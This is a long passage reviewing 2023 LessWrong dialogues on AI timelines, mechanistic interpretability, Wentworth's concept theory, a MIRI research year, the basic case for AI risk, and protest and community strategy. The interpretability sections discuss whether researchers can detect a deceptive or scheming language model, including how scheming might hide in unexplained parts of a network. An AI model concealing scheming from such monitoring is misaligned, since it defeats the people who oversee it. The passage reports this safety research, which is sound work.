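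In 2026 Kokotajlo returned to the scenario in the comments on *AI Timelines* and thought the world was roughly at stage 4, some months late. The exception was continual learning, because labs updated their models about once a month instead of training them continuously on new data. Another commenter replied that, if so, the three participants should now hold the probabilities they had given for stage 4, and guessed that all three actually held lower ones. The commenter also doubted that many people outside programming let AI manage their shopping and passwords.

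Erdil said his warning about vagueness had come true, but many of his predictions had underestimated the pace of progress. He couldn't remember how he had interpreted stage 4 when he gave it 30 percent. He placed the actual world at about the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in 2023, and said that only something above the 90th would justify the 30 percent. This is reasonable if he had imagined something more impressive, but nobody can check because he hadn't written down what he imagined.

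One commenter suggested multiplying all the waiting times in the scenario by 1.7, which moves stage 4 to the last quarter of 2026 and superintelligence to mid-2028. The scenario's original date for superintelligence has passed, but this does not refute Kokotajlo, who has said that the scenario was a thought experiment and ran a year or two ahead of his real forecast. By Anthropic's own figures, stage 5 has not arrived either. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models.

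The 99 percent forecasts are still open. Kokotajlo's median date is late 2027, and employment figures will not settle the question even then, because the forecasts concern only what AI could do. The starting row of his scenario gives a cleaner comparison. If AGI arrives by 2027, the odds that his model is better than Erdil's rise by a factor of 50/6, or about 8. If it does not, the odds shift towards Erdil's model by a factor of 94/50, or about 1.9, so AGI by 2027 would be much stronger evidence for Kokotajlo's model than its absence would be for Erdil's.

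Kokotajlo also told readers that he expected progress on long-term memory and exploratory work, and that he would admit being totally wrong about something if four years passed without it. When a reader asked whether he might blame government restrictions for a failed forecast, he proposed checking the largest training run of 2030. If it used about as much computing power as those of 2023, a crackdown would be responsible. If it used many times more on the same kind of system and AGI had still not arrived, he would have been wrong.

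### Reviews and whether anyone moved

LessWrong's team curated the dialogue and praised its clear questions and opening summary, since dialogues can be "a little tricky to wade through". A reviewer for the LessWrong Review, whose results came out in February 2025, thought that most of the dialogue's considerations were still relevant, and that progress had been much faster than in Erdil's typical future and somewhat slower than in Kokotajlo's scenario. This reviewer's own estimate had moved to about the geometric mean of Cotra's and Kokotajlo's, or roughly seven years (√(4 × 13) ≈ 7.2). Another reviewer was less impressed. They thought most of the discussion was wasted on general considerations about how long things take, and trusted Kokotajlo because he had a specific model of how AGI would work.

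Cotra replied that her timelines had shortened to about the same length as the first reviewer's. Around the time of the dialogue, she had launched a programme to fund tests of AI agents. She had expected agents to be halfway to top scores by the end of 2024, but they were progressing almost twice as fast. A commenter objected that in one set of cybersecurity tasks, AI models had failed every attempt at nearly all the tasks that took people over 40 minutes. Someone answered that these times came from the fastest professional teams, so ordinary experts would need much longer. Cotra also reported some evidence for longer timelines. She had expected to have a useful AI assistant for booking flights and shopping before AI could do hour-long coding tasks, but she still had none.

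Erdil moved from 40 years to 30, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown so fast. He thought coherence and agency had improved only about as quickly as he had expected. His later essay for Epoch AI gives a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work. Kokotajlo still gave 2027 for AGI in his reply to the review. He then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario whose timeline resembled his median when the team began. By publication, his median had moved somewhat later, as his co-author Eli Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

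Cotra and Erdil attributed their changes to new results, and neither credited the dialogue. The first reviewer suggested that the dialogue's most important effect may have been to give Kokotajlo a prototype for the scenario exercise, which he and others then ran several times. Kokotajlo reported that participants valued writing their own median scenario more than the discussion that followed, so later versions consisted mostly of writing.

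## Dialogues on interpretability and other research agendas

In autumn 2023, other researchers on LessWrong argued about which research is worth doing. It is harder to say what would prove someone wrong in these arguments than in the three forecasters' November disagreement about when something would happen. Two conversations were about mechanistic interpretability, one was about a mathematical theory of concepts, and one was about a year of work at MIRI that had produced little.

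### Reverse engineering or starting again

Reverse-engineering a neural network means working out the algorithm carried out by its weights, the numbers it learns in training, in a form a person can follow. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had written an essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, doubting that this would do much for safety. Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on interpretability at Apollo Research, disagreed, and the two debated it in public for an hour at a LessWrong community weekend on 23 September 2023. The post *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, by Mateusz, Charbel and Lucius, is an edited transcript of that debate, so the exchange was spoken rather than written.

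Segerie began with deception, which some researchers hoped to rule out by listing every feature inside a model and showing that none was deceptive. He thought nobody had specified this procedure properly, and that deception might be so diffuse that no single part of the model is deceptive. He also cited a study of the circuit that GPT-2, an early language model, uses to choose between "John" and "Mary" when continuing a sentence. He considered the study excellent, but the circuit was already huge and still didn't account for all of the model's performance on that one choice.

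Bushnaq agreed that most published interpretability was "very, very bad". The only result he accepted as real reverse engineering was Neel Nanda's account of a small network that does modular addition. He thought researchers were studying the wrong units. Asking what a neuron stands for, he said, is like recording the transistors in a laptop and asking which one is the Safari transistor. An engineer should first map the transistors back to program code, and can then study each program separately.

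He believed such a mapping exists because networks work on data they were not trained on. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, as many as GPT-3 has parameters, could fit the training text but would do horribly on new text, because it is almost a lookup table. GPT-3 works on new text, so the function it has learned must have a much shorter description than its list of weights.

Bushnaq supported this with singular learning theory, which corrects a standard formula for penalising complex models. The penalty is commonly written as (d/2) × ln n for a model with d parameters and n data points. The formula assumes every setting of the parameters produces a different function, but in a neural network many settings produce the same one. The model behaves as if it had d − 1 parameters if the best settings form a line, and d − 2 if they form a plane. Bushnaq said this effective number of parameters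 seems to be far below d for trained networks.

Segerie called this probably one of the best arguments for the feasibility of interpretability he had ever heard, and accepted it "to a reasonable extent". But he saw no reason why people should be able to understand the short description. Bushnaq had already said it took an "additional leap of faith" to think the description would look like an algorithm one can run. As a test, he had proposed that someone who understood a language model this well could write a decent one by hand in Python, without any training. Whether people could understand the description was the sharpest crux they reached, and neither man gave a probability.

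They also disagreed about the alternative of writing an AI from scratch. Segerie thought that doing this with help from language models would be easier than decoding an opaque AI, just as a programmer may prefer rewriting a confusing module to patching it. He added that a readable version of GPT-4 would probably advance AI capabilities more than safety. Bushnaq accepted that danger but argued that an AI able to invent the missing algorithms would be clever enough to deceive its users before anyone had solved alignment. Segerie replied that this objection applied to reverse engineering too, and concluded, "We didn't converge." Bushnaq did not have time to give his long answer.

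The conversation recorded a case for interpretability that did not depend on the field's published results. Bushnaq kept his method vague because he thought sharing the details was dangerous, and Segerie found it hard to believe in good research that nobody could read. In a note added to the transcript, Segerie said he had since changed his view a bit on listing features, but he credited a new paper from Anthropic.

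### How much an explanation must cover

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is a dialogue published on 1 December. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, were sceptical of mechanistic interpretability, Nanda of Google DeepMind defended it, and Habryka facilitated. Greenblatt wrote that Segerie's essay had dissuaded him from writing a similar post, although he disagreed with parts of it. The dialogue therefore contains a sceptical case that he might otherwise not have written down.

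Researchers measure how much of a component they have explained by replacing it. They first replace its output with its average, which removes whatever the component contributes, and the model's loss (its error in predicting the next word) goes up. Then they replace the component with code that does what they think it does, and see how much of the damage this repairs:

fraction explained = (loss with average − loss with code) / (loss with average − loss of intact model).

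If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 4.0 with the average and 3.8 with the code, the explanation has recovered 20 percent. These figures are invented, but 20 percent is about what the participants expected for an "induction head", a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it.

Shlegeris first said that "they do induction" might be less than 1 percent of an explanation of these heads. Nanda found this crazily low and asked whether he meant the replacement test. Shlegeris said he didn't, and that the explanation might score 10 to 20 percent on that test. Greenblatt thought this fitted Redwood's experiments. Within a few turns, they had moved from an apparent factual dispute to discussing how good a score needs to be.

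Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 Small that mostly stops the model from repeating words. His students had explained 77 percent of its effect, or 30 to 40 percent with a more specific explanation. Shlegeris wanted something closer to "many nines of reliability". He pointed out that GPT-2 Small is already most of the way to GPT-4 by the replacement measure, so an explanation can score very well without covering anything that makes GPT-4 clever.

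Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98 percent of the loss would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5, though he said he should check the figures. For example, if a baseline that uses only word frequencies has a loss of 7.0, GPT-3.5 has a loss of 2.1 and GPT-4 has a loss of 2.0, then GPT-3.5 scores (7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 98 percent as an "explanation" of GPT-4. Greenblatt concluded that explanations of large models need to recover about 99 percent.

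Nanda called this a compelling point. He replied that GPT-4 probably gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, so researchers might study those things directly. He also suspected that some of the missing percentage comes from the test itself, because replacing one component disturbs others that depend on its usual output. Shlegeris asked why he didn't conclude that the explanation was wrong. Nanda said he would be "notably less optimistic" if 99 percent were necessary, because he expected models to be a big stack of boring heuristics that nobody could explain so completely.

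Shlegeris proposed a test in which researchers would find a task that a large model does much better than a small one, then use an explanation taken from the large model to close 80 percent of the gap. He expected this to fail, and told Nanda that the result was a crux for one of Nanda's favourite arguments for interpretability. Nanda wanted to reflect on whether he should now agree with the broader point.

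The sceptics' cruxes were about practical results. Nanda listed questions he hoped his students could answer, such as why a model refuses a request, and asked Shlegeris whether success on any of them would significantly change his view. Shlegeris said it would, and that he would be "shocked and very impressed". For refusals, Greenblatt suggested that the researchers should be able to construct requests that look innocent but that the model strongly refuses. Nanda sketched the project for Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. The researchers would find the components that matter most for refusal, change "bomb" to "carrot" in a request to see which of them respond, and look for interpretable features inside those. He left the steps after that unspecified.

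Greenblatt also thought that interpretability, even if it went well, was unlikely to give him evidence strong enough to cut the odds that a model was scheming by more than a factor of ten. For someone who starts at 20 percent, a tenfold cut in the odds leaves about a 2.4 percent chance of scheming. He argued that any unexplained part could contain the scheming, and that even a complete explanation might be too large for anyone to rule out dangerous interactions between its parts. He thought it could be much easier to find strong evidence that a model is deceptive. Habryka suggested looking for "murder and deception-associated neurons" firing during innocent questions. Greenblatt preferred a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the network first. Nanda agreed that this was the obvious thing to try.

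At the end, Greenblatt was sad that they hadn't reached "a consensus or a crux" on several important claims. This seems a little harsh, because Nanda had said what would make him less optimistic and Shlegeris had said what would impress him. Each had given a crux of his own, but these were different claims, so they didn't find a double crux.

### Sparse autoencoders and the giraffe

Another reason for Nanda's hope was that current explanations might be poor only because networks store many concepts in overlapping form, known as superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this by rewriting a model's internal activity using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Nanda told the sceptics that better autoencoders might bring more clarity, though he would be surprised if they reached 99 percent.

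Bushnaq criticized this idea in the comments under the dialogue. He imagined a network that draws animals using fifty variables, such as furriness, size and length of tail. Its drawing layers represent each animal only as settings of these variables and contain no concept of a giraffe. A sparse autoencoder trained on those layers would probably still find a "giraffe" feature and an "elephant" feature, because the requests include giraffes and elephants. A researcher would then have learned about the data but not the algorithm. Someone who set the variables by hand could get the network to draw a unicorn, which the researcher couldn't have predicted from a list of known animals.

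The commenter nostalgebraist thought the criticism was excellent but the example was unrepresentative. A language model does a vast number of tasks, roughly one at a time, so most of its variables are idle at any moment, even if each task uses its own variables in combination. The limited number of features also pushes the autoencoder towards representing animals with fifty reusable variables instead of a separate feature for each of a thousand species.

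Sam Marks had run a relevant experiment, in which he and his collaborators trained autoencoders on a small language model and then on the same model with random weights. The features from the random model looked bad. Most had no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single word. Adam Jermyn reported a similar result from Anthropic. The autoencoders were therefore picking up something that training had put into the network. This rules out the crudest form of Bushnaq's objection, but a trained network could still carry information about giraffes without using "giraffe" as a step in its calculation.

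### Interpretability since 2023

Nanda has moved towards the sceptics. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully and now sees interpretability as one useful tool among many. In Wiblin's summary, a "low chance of incredibly big deal" had become a "high chance of medium big deal". By May 2025, Nanda had published a post titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which is close to what Greenblatt had told him. The change is smaller than it looks, because Nanda had already said in the dialogue that explaining the gist of a mechanism might be enough, and that he was pessimistic about proving a model safe by listing its features.

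Greenblatt's and Shlegeris's expectations about full reverse engineering have held up better than Nanda's initial hopes. Their advice to aim at useful tasks also fits the role Nanda now sees for the field. But Nanda's change of mind doesn't show whether 99 percent is necessary, and others became more hopeful. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay on interpretability that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track and had a real chance of success. He also warned that AI was further ahead than interpretability and advancing very quickly.

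Andy Arditi reported the refusal project's first experiments on 8 December 2023, using Llama 2 7B Chat, the model Nanda had proposed a week earlier. His post links to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, as does a February 2026 post by LawrenceC. In the title of that post, LawrenceC grants much of Bushnaq's point, accepting that features are sometimes not the units a model really computes with, but adds that this may not be a problem.

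Bushnaq kept looking for better units, and his research became public. AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) discusses a paper on which Bushnaq is a joint first author. The paper's title refers to minimising "mechanistic description length" by working in "parameter space", which fits his 2023 argument that a network's algorithm has a shorter description than its weights. The method is meant to find structure, which is still a long way from writing a language model by hand. Bushnaq had also told Segerie that good interpretability need not take particularly long. Sixteen months later, he and Nanda both co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with Sharkey, Chughtai and others. Bushnaq had given no date, so he can't be shown to be wrong, but Segerie's description of the work as "quite difficult" has held up well so far.

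### Wentworth's theory of shared concepts

John Wentworth studies when two minds that see the same world will form the same concepts. Habryka was evaluating Wentworth's application for a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety research, and suggested doing part of the evaluation as a dialogue so that others could learn from it. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* begins with Habryka saying, in what he admitted was a caricature, that Wentworth was working on translating between human and AI concepts "just like everyone else these days". Wentworth replied with his main result from the past few months.

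Suppose two models make identical predictions about a gas but use different hidden variables to do it. Temperature, in the first model, has two properties. Distant regions of the gas are independent of each other given the temperature, and anyone can estimate the temperature precisely from either region alone. The result has two parts:

- If a hidden variable M in the second model also makes distant regions independent, temperature is a function of M.
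- If anyone can estimate M precisely from either region alone, M is a function of temperature.

Habryka wanted a proof outline, but they moved on to other questions. The proof of the exact case is short. Measuring either region gives the temperature. Given M, the regions are independent, so the two temperature readings are also independent, yet they always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so M must determine the temperature. Swapping the roles of M and temperature proves the second part. Wentworth said that approximate versions also hold.

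Habryka's best objection involved trees. By the same reasoning, the typical genome of oaks should be part of what a medieval thinker meant by the essence of oak, since a few trees are enough to estimate it. But if Wentworth carved his social security number into two oaks, anyone could recover both the genome and the number from all the oaks but one, whichever one they left out, even though the number is plainly not part of the essence of oak. Wentworth called this a great example. He replied that the condition should allow leaving out more than one tree, a stronger requirement that he usually wanted anyway. He added that if someone carved the number into enough oaks, it really would become part of the concept, because people can change which concepts are natural by changing the world.

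The theorem doesn't guarantee that a real AI contains any variable of this kind. Habryka noted that an AI could be a huge lookup table, and Wentworth agreed but hoped that AIs do contain such variables. If they do, people could decode enough of an AI's internal language to state a goal in it, direct the AI's search at that goal, and later transfer the goal to a more powerful successor.

Wentworth and Habryka disagreed mainly about what to do next. Wentworth planned to build rough products, because almost nobody had usefully built on his technical writing and his ideas might be dangerous to share precisely when they were most useful. Fewer than half a dozen people had found technical problems in his work. Habryka thought six was "kind of decent", and that people in this field seldom reach well-founded beliefs without arguing for them in public. Neither said what would change his mind. The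 dialogue was mainly useful as an explanation, and Habryka's tree problem revealed a condition missing from the first statement of the theorem.

### A year of research at MIRI

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) used the dialogue feature in September, before its public launch. Bird Concept and Raemon, of the LessWrong team, interviewed Thomas Kwa about the year he had just spent on a MIRI project that Nate Soares mentored part-time. Jeremy Gillen, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett added their own accounts. The project team had set out to study the "sharp left turn", Soares's idea that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations further than its alignment does. It ended up trying to understand goal-directed thinking in general.

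Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with the results. He thought the project had too few concrete problems and no way to tell whether it was making progress. Soares talked to the team for about four hours a day, but only one week in six, and Kwa often felt unable to disagree with him. Gillen had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, although he agreed that the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment. He found Kwa's complaint about the lack of concrete problems odd, because turning vague confusions into concrete problems was the skill they were there to learn. Kwa replied that people learning a skill should choose problems they can solve at least half the time. Hebbar thought his own problem was concrete enough, and suggested that one person can understand an informal problem intuitively without being able to pass on that intuition. Barnett placed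 himself between Kwa and Gillen.

Soares replied only after the others had written their accounts. He said he had never offered to be a mentor; Hebbar had asked him, and he had been happy to give money but reluctant to give much time, so they had settled for a "sad/grudging" compromise. The dialogue prints these versions side by side, whereas a joint report would have had to reconcile them or leave some out. From Soares's side, Kwa's planning mistakes look like the known drawbacks of an arrangement he had doubted from the start.

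The most precise numbers were about secrecy and appeared only in the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*. The team had shared little because Soares's way of thinking might help AI companies build more capable systems. Kwa now gave a 15 percent chance that it would help them and, if so, a 15 to 50 percent chance that it would spread, depending on how freely the team talked. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 2 to 8 percent chance of both. Earlier, he would have put the first figure at 45 percent, which raises the combined chance to about 7 to 22 percent. Soares added that the agreement left decisions about confidentiality to Hebbar's judgement, not his own, and that the rest of the team may never have been told this.

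Kwa came closest to a crux when he asked whether "deconfusion", the early work of making vague ideas precise, is what alignment research most lacks. He thought data mattered more. John von Neumann had worked out from theory that hereditary information must be digital, but scientists needed X-ray images of crystals to find the structure of DNA. Kwa also argued that physicists could easily have discovered relativity if they could have observed clocks drifting on GPS satellites.

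A commenter called aysja, who had trained in neuroscience and had not been invited to take part, replied that people usually rely on theory to decide which facts to collect. Neuroscientists had gathered ever finer data for a hundred years and still understood very little. The discoverers of DNA's structure had credited Erwin Schrödinger, who predicted in 1944 that the hereditary molecule would be a crystal without a repeating pattern. Kwa then marked his remark about relativity as one on which the comment had changed his mind, the clearest such change in any of the four conversations. He had assumed that the equations were the hard part, but Hendrik Lorentz had found them by 1904, a year before Einstein published the theory that explained them.

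## Dialogues on the case for AI risk and on strategy

In LessWrong's thread for finding dialogue partners, Oliver Habryka offered to discuss "the basic case for AI X-risk" slowly, without pointing to long chains of existing explanations. X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The user Max H accepted, and the two wrote *Trying to deconfuse some core AI x-risk problems*. In two other early dialogues, the participants took the risk as given and discussed what to do about it.

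### Habryka and Max H on the basic case

Max H replied to the offer with the core argument that once something smarter than humans exists, everyone dies soon afterwards unless many things have already gone right in a complicated way. He thought most recent results concerned minds below human level and were mostly irrelevant to this. That makes the argument hard to test in advance, because researchers in 2023 could only experiment on the kind of system he considered uninformative.

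Max H looked for support in mathematics instead. He grouped logic, probability theory, expected utility theory and decision theory together as "Law", and claimed that a system is capable to the degree that it embodies them. In the comments, a reader asked which properties make a system Lawful, and whether anyone could show in a toy setting that capability requires these properties or that they imply danger. The reader pointed out that existing theorems show that optimal agents are dangerous in various precise senses. To use these theorems, Max H would have to show that optimal agents are Lawful and that Lawful agents are dangerous.

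Max H replied that he was claiming the first of these without showing it. He found the "coherence theorems" fairly convincing. According to the best-known theorem, an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some quantity. One condition is completeness, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

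People often violate completeness. Someone may be unable to choose between a job in Paris and one in Rome, even after the Paris employer adds a small bonus. The usual objection is that such a person might swap Paris with the bonus for Rome, then Rome for Paris without the bonus, and lose the bonus for nothing. A reader cited work on "invulnerable incomplete preferences", in which an agent avoids such losses by following a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Roughly, the rule stops the agent from ending up with something worse than an option it gave up. The reader said that this makes it possible to design an agent that lets people switch it off.

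Max H answered that anyone able to build such an agent could just as easily build one with complete preferences, which would often be simpler and more natural. He added that a powerful agent following the rule would still tend to get what it wants. To turn his first answer into a prediction of what people will build, and not just what they could, he would need some measure of "simpler and more natural", but he offered only intuition.

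Max H's other argument started from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI can combine nearly any level of intelligence with nearly any goal. He inferred that powerful agents are dangerous by default, because only a small fraction of the large effects they could have on the world are desirable. A reader objected that the thesis covers only what is possible, and that the inference works only for someone who knows nothing about which goals an AI will have.

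An invented example shows what they disagreed about. Say that 1 in 1,000 possible large effects is good for people, and that training makes each good effect w times as likely as each bad one. Then

P(good) = 0.001w / (0.001w + 0.999).

The probability is 0.1 percent if training makes no difference (w = 1), 50 percent if w is about 1,000, and 91 percent if w is 10,000. The reader suspected that this was the critical disagreement, and believed that even weak information about an AI's goals would make it safe by default. Neither of them suggested a value for w, or a way to estimate it for a system more capable than any that existed.

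The participants ended up disagreeing about who had to prove what and what counts as evidence. Max H thought that people who accept the orthogonality thesis and the possibility of powerful artificial minds must show that their own method produces a safe one. The reader who had asked for more rigour could not name such a method, but replied that researchers who have not examined their basic reasons for worry are "building on air". Another reply suggested starting with a weak bias towards certain goals, as the genome does, then training the AI on human preferences until the error is low. If Max H's opening comment is right, success with this approach in a weak system would be little evidence that it would work in a strong one.

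Max H and his readers were asking each other for proofs before they had agreed on what "Lawful" or "powerful" meant. *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* had a plan that might have helped them. Its participants would first state their theses, then ask about facts they expected each other to have missed, and only then look for concrete cruxes.

The dialogue also touched on remedies, including a textbook to make people more Lawful and gene therapy to make them more intelligent. One reader called this "a dream that won't work". Another thought it might be enough to reach a few leading thinkers who did not yet work on alignment, but doubted that gene therapy could be ready within five years. The first reader still preferred to use AI to help existing researchers.

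### Elmore and Miles on protest

Holly Elmore organises protests for a pause in AI development, and Rob Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, the facilitator, jacobjacob, explained that he had brought them together because he was trying to decide what he thought of such protests. They started in writing, then continued aloud and published a transcript. The dialogue was online by 20 October 2023, the day before a protest that Elmore was helping to organise in several countries.

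Miles had attended an earlier protest with a sign that read "Careful Now", because he couldn't think of much else that he fully believed and that would fit on a sign. He said it felt "almost dishonest" to shout for a policy when he gave it at least a 20 percent chance of making things worse. A 20 percent chance of harm is not much of an argument against a policy by itself, because if the policy does good the other 80 percent of the time, its expected value is positive as long as the harm is less than four times the good. But Miles was bothered by sounding more certain than he was. Elmore answered that the audience takes away a broader message than the policy, which is that AI is dangerous and that there is a feasible solution that doesn't involve building it.

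They next discussed whether developers should have to prove that AI is safe. Elmore wanted to pause both development and deployment until developers had proved it. Miles said this was closer to a crux for him. He thought most AI was good and would stay good for a while. He argued that when a company releases a biased system, people complain, governments act and the company fixes it. Demanding proof in advance, he thought, might leave more problems unsolved for longer. Elmore asked what would happen if the first mistakes of a powerful AI were too big to correct. Miles agreed that AGI was different, because it might produce fifty years of new technology in one year and might achieve its own goals instead of people's.

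Miles and Elmore roughly agreed about the danger but not about how to describe it in public. Miles did not want to mix AGI with older complaints about technology. He said that if someone gives three arguments, opponents can answer the weakest and appear to win. Elmore accepted this for debates but was unsure that it applied to advocacy, where warnings about job losses might bring in people whom warnings about extinction would not. A survey experiment could compare the two messages, but neither proposed one.

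Miles was soon convinced that a pause would be better than no pause, but not that advocating one would improve the world, because political actions often have the opposite of their intended effect. Elmore mentioned a co-organiser who thought advocating a pause was more clearly good than pausing.

One of the speakers then suggested that their double crux might be the idea that advocacy is intractable while the technical problem is not. They did disagree about this. Miles found technical questions complicated but possible to break down. Elmore, who had trained as an evolutionary biologist, was used to experiments that fail 60 times and then suddenly work, so she expected technical problems in the real world to be very hard. But nobody asked whether Miles would start campaigning if he became convinced that Elmore was right, or whether she would stop if she became convinced that he was.

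Miles also thought that technology usually achieves more than activism. His examples were birth control, cheap renewable energy and meat substitutes. Elmore largely agreed, but compared his view to believing that nobody ever finds $20 on the ground because someone would already have picked it up. In a note added later, Miles suggested looking for places where technology was already causing good changes and a little activism could speed them up. He guessed that most such places had enough activists, and Elmore added that AI safety definitely did not.

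The rest of the conversation was mostly about whether someone can be an activist and still think clearly. Miles compared careful reasoning to making computer chips in a clean room, and politics to mud wrestling. He worried that people who choose words to persuade forget why they chose them and come to believe them. Elmore thought people could switch between careful reasoning and politics. She also denied that she was sliding towards whatever was easiest. Her message at a protest outside Meta's San Francisco building had been that the company should not share its model weights. She thought this message was simple, but people misunderstood it, and someone on Twitter implied that it was racist.

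At the end, jacobjacob asked what had changed. Miles had come closer to thinking that rationalists' reluctance to consider advocacy was irrational by their own standards, though he was "not completely sold". He still didn't want to do advocacy himself, but he wanted somebody to. Elmore had found more support for her suspicion that many people in her community share his aversion but won't tell her. She understood Miles better, but did not report changing her mind about protests.

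Readers discussed the possible double crux. One argued that history, particularly COVID, shows that politics is harder than technology. Miles agreed that humanity had done brilliantly on the technical problem of COVID but failed overall because of politics, and he wondered how likely it was that researchers would solve alignment and fail in the same way. This weakens his case for leaving politics alone, because if politicians can waste a technical success, the difficulty of politics is a reason for more people to work on it.

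Other readers argued about the slogan "Pause AI". One compared building AGI to boarding a plane whose engineers put the chance of a catastrophic failure above 10 percent. Another replied that narrow AI was more like texting your family instead of flying to see them, and that a pause should not stop people from texting. A third thought that an exemption for narrow AI would encourage companies to describe dangerous systems as narrow.

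### Habryka and kave on an ecosystem that may do harm

*Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world* came from Habryka and kave's trial of the dialogue format. They introduced it as something like a chat log between friends. Habryka feared that the people and organisations around AI safety would make the world a lot worse, and that he was helping them do it by running LessWrong.

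He argued in terms of expected value. His work does some good directly, but it also strengthens the ecosystem. If a stronger ecosystem does net harm and his work strengthens it a lot, his total effect is negative however well he runs the site, and he should "just go home or something". At first, kave thought he meant that he should try to fix the ecosystem, and they spent a few turns separating that conclusion from the one about going home.

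kave thought that direct effects are usually large, so D deserved more weight. kave also thought Habryka could improve E, since an ecosystem consists of what its members do, and he could influence them through his own writing, new features, moderation and recruitment. Habryka replied that none of this would stop LessWrong from supplying talented people to AI companies, or would have helped anyone notice sooner what was wrong at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after its founder had become a major donor to effective altruism. He was more hopeful about clear explanations of AI risk and facts that people could easily verify, because others would find these harder to co-opt. In the notation above, they have a high D and a low k.

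kave said that they had "some crux" about whether other people could take over what Habryka built. If prominent users of LessWrong behaved badly, kave thought, he would be in a good position to criticise them. But kave then admitted to being somewhat confused about this, since Habryka would not control the site's future direction. Later kave hoped that honest argument would prove hard to suppress, and thought it would help to know more about the history of communities that outsiders had destroyed. This was the only evidence either of them named that might settle part of the dispute.

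Habryka's own crux was that much of the good he had done might have come from exposing bad behaviour. He didn't want to give that up, but he was afraid of "getting got", or joining a campaign against people who had done nothing wrong. kave tried twice to describe how this might happen. In the first case, powerful people pressed Habryka to shun someone who had rudely criticised AI companies. Habryka said this didn't match his fear, because he trusted his own judgement of those companies and the danger was pressure he would not notice. In the second, everyone admired a new organisation, another group's projects got in its way, and Habryka became angry with that group and advised people not to work there. Habryka said this was closer to what he feared.

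kave suggested that someone who might be receiving misleading evidence should be less confident and act less forcefully. Habryka agreed about confidence but not about force. People mostly ignore moderate criticism, he said, so nothing happens unless one person really pushes. kave granted that it could be right to push for someone's exclusion while only 60 percent sure that they were a bad actor. But Habryka expected social pressure to distort more than his opinion of individuals. It would also affect which alignment research he believed in and how likely he thought disaster was.

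They considered narrower rules, such as judging people only by what they contribute to LessWrong. Habryka said he had been slower to ban users who did good work elsewhere, so he was already judging more than their posts. By the end he had only one modest plan, which was to comment on many of the site's most popular posts and become a source of judgement himself. He didn't know how to make his thinking clear to the internet, but thought he might be able to learn. The dialogue ends there, and one reader asked for some sign of whether a conversation was finished or ongoing.

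### Facts, values and trust

The claims closest to being cruxes in these conversations included some about facts, some about values, and some about whose facts to trust. Resolving a factual crux can settle a disagreement about facts but not one about values, and it is of limited use to people who don't know whose facts to trust.

| Claim in dispute | Kind of dispute | Evidence that somebody suggested |
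|---|---|---|
| A capable mind must be close to Lawful | Facts | A proof in a toy setting, or a concrete counterexample |
| Training makes good goals likely | Facts | Low error in training |
| Politics is less tractable than technical work | Facts | COVID, in the comments |
| Honest people should not simplify their message | Values, partly facts | None |
| Outsiders can take over LessWrong | Facts and trust | The history of other communities |
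| Habryka can judge accusations fairly | Trust | None |

None of these claims passes all four tests for a sharp crux, and nobody gave a probability for any of them. The arguments about risk do best on the third test, because a proof or counterexample can settle a logical claim, and Max H and his reader had asked each other for these. The strategy dialogues come closer to passing the second test, because their participants proposed shared cruxes themselves, though they didn't check whether both would change their minds. "Lawful" and "intractable" are too vague to pass the first test.

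Miles ended up wanting other people to organise protests, so better facts might have changed his view of protests without getting him to organise one. Habryka's difficulty was that he would have to learn about an accused organisation from members of the same community whose influence on him he feared.

Elmore, now executive director of PauseAI US, has become less trusting since then. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira introduces her as no longer willing to give AI insiders the benefit of the doubt. She accuses Yudkowsky and Shapira himself, among others, of selling out. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* recounts that when Joe Carlsmith, a researcher formerly at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic, she publicly commented "Sellout". In 2023 she had guessed that people avoided protests because they feared for their job prospects,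 but said she didn't know how justified the fear was.

### Who took no part

In these dialogues, nobody spoke for the organisations under discussion. Elmore described her protest against Meta, but nobody from Meta was there to explain why the company shared its models. Habryka worried about the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and about AI companies, and kave could only guess at their side of the story. The speakers in the Elmore–Miles dialogue did not discuss the rest of the world, and a reader asked why, since Russia and China might use an American and European pause to get ahead. Any supporter of a pause needs an answer to that.

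The way participants were invited helps explain the gap. The 2019 Facebook thread included sceptics such as LeCun because he started it, on a site he already used. On LessWrong, participants mostly invited people they knew or had read there. Employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo from OpenAI and Nanda from Google DeepMind, joined other dialogues, but they were not in charge of company policy.

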